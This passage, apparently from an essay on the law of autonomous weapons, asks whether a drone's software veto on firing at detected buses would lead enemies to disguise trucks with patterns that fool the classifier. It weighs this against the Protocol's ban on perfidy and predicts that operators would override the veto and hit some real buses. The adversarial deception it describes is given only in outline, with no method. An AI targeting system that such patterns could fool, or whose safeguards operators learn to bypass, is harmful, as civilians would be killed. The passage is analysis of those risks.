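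A veto that makes drones hold fire whenever they detect a bus would also give the other side a reason to put patterns on its trucks that make them register as buses. The Protocol permits camouflage and decoys but forbids feigning civilian status in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy. It is unsettled whether a pattern that deceives only software could break that rule, and using one only to get a truck through safely may not count as killing by deceit. Once operators have seen a few such trucks, though, they will have a reason to override the veto, and some of the vehicles they override it for will be real buses.
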